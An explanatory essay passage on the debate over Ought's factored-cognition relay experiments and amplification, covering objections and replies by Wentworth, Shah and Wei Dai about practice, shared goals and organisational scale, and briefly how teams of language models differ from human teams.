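### Practice, shared goals and scale

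The simplest reply to Wentworth is that the relay players were beginners. Goldhaber and Evans thought players might improve as they developed ways to divide problems and coordinate. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, added that an organisation made of copies of one AI system would have to work out a good procedure only once, whereas a company has to train every employee. Wentworth accepted this point but said supporters should then make such procedures central to their proposals and test them on people.

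Shah had also predicted poor results before anyone played. He guessed that one hard problem would take a relay more than 50 times as long as it would take him, or over 250 hours of work. That is five times as much as the players spent on all 40 problems together. He would have been much more optimistic about turns of 30 minutes. If both sides expected the relay to go badly, its failure is only weak evidence for either side.

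Others replied that Ought had deliberately chosen hard tests, so success would have been strong evidence for factored cognition, while failure would be only weak evidence against it. Starting with such tests is reasonable, but if no practical experiment could provide strong evidence against an idea, its supporters can't treat the lack of a decisive failure as support.

In another reply, Wei Dai, who also writes on alignment, pointed out that economists mostly explain the inefficiency of firms by their members' conflicting interests, whereas copies of one person or machine would want the same thing. Wentworth answered that he had worked in start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant said that his housemates trusted one another during the pandemic, yet spent hours negotiating over precautions until they put a price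 on each unit of risk. Even people who mean well often don't know how much their requests burden others.

Bad answers can also spread among people who share the same goal. Wentworth imagined someone far down the tree who returns a persuasive but mistaken argument. Each person above passes on what seems most convincing, so a very large tree may select for persuasiveness. The students in Paris who read one another's arguments judged them well, but those arguments were short and complete. Ought's judges, who saw isolated steps, were much easier to mislead.

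The replies about scale are the hardest to test. The longest relay had 41 turns, but if each worker can ask two sub-questions and the process repeats 100 times, amplification imitates an organisation of about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, a 31-digit number. Shah thought an organisation of that size might use methods no human organisation has tried. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that anyone can defend a failing idea by saying it might work on a far larger scale.

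Shah agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if a small organisation of limited workers already does at least slightly better than one such worker. Small gains from each added level could add up to a large gain over many levels, but small losses would build up in the same way. Researchers could test this with people by giving the same kind of problem to trees of one, two, three and four levels, with the same amount of time and text for each worker. Ought made a first attempt by comparing depths one and two, but the difference was too small to settle the question.

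### Why teams of language models are a different test

In 2025 and 2026, researchers also studied whether teams of language models match their best member. Their results bear only indirectly on people, because a team of models could fail for reasons that don't apply to people, or succeed by avoiding delays that people can't. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) points out that crowd workers may be slow to write long texts, while language models are more sensitive to instructions and more likely to make up information. A model can also read in seconds the ten pages of notes that took a relay player a whole turn to read. And copies of one model tend to miss the same things, so they have less to gain from one another than people with different training.
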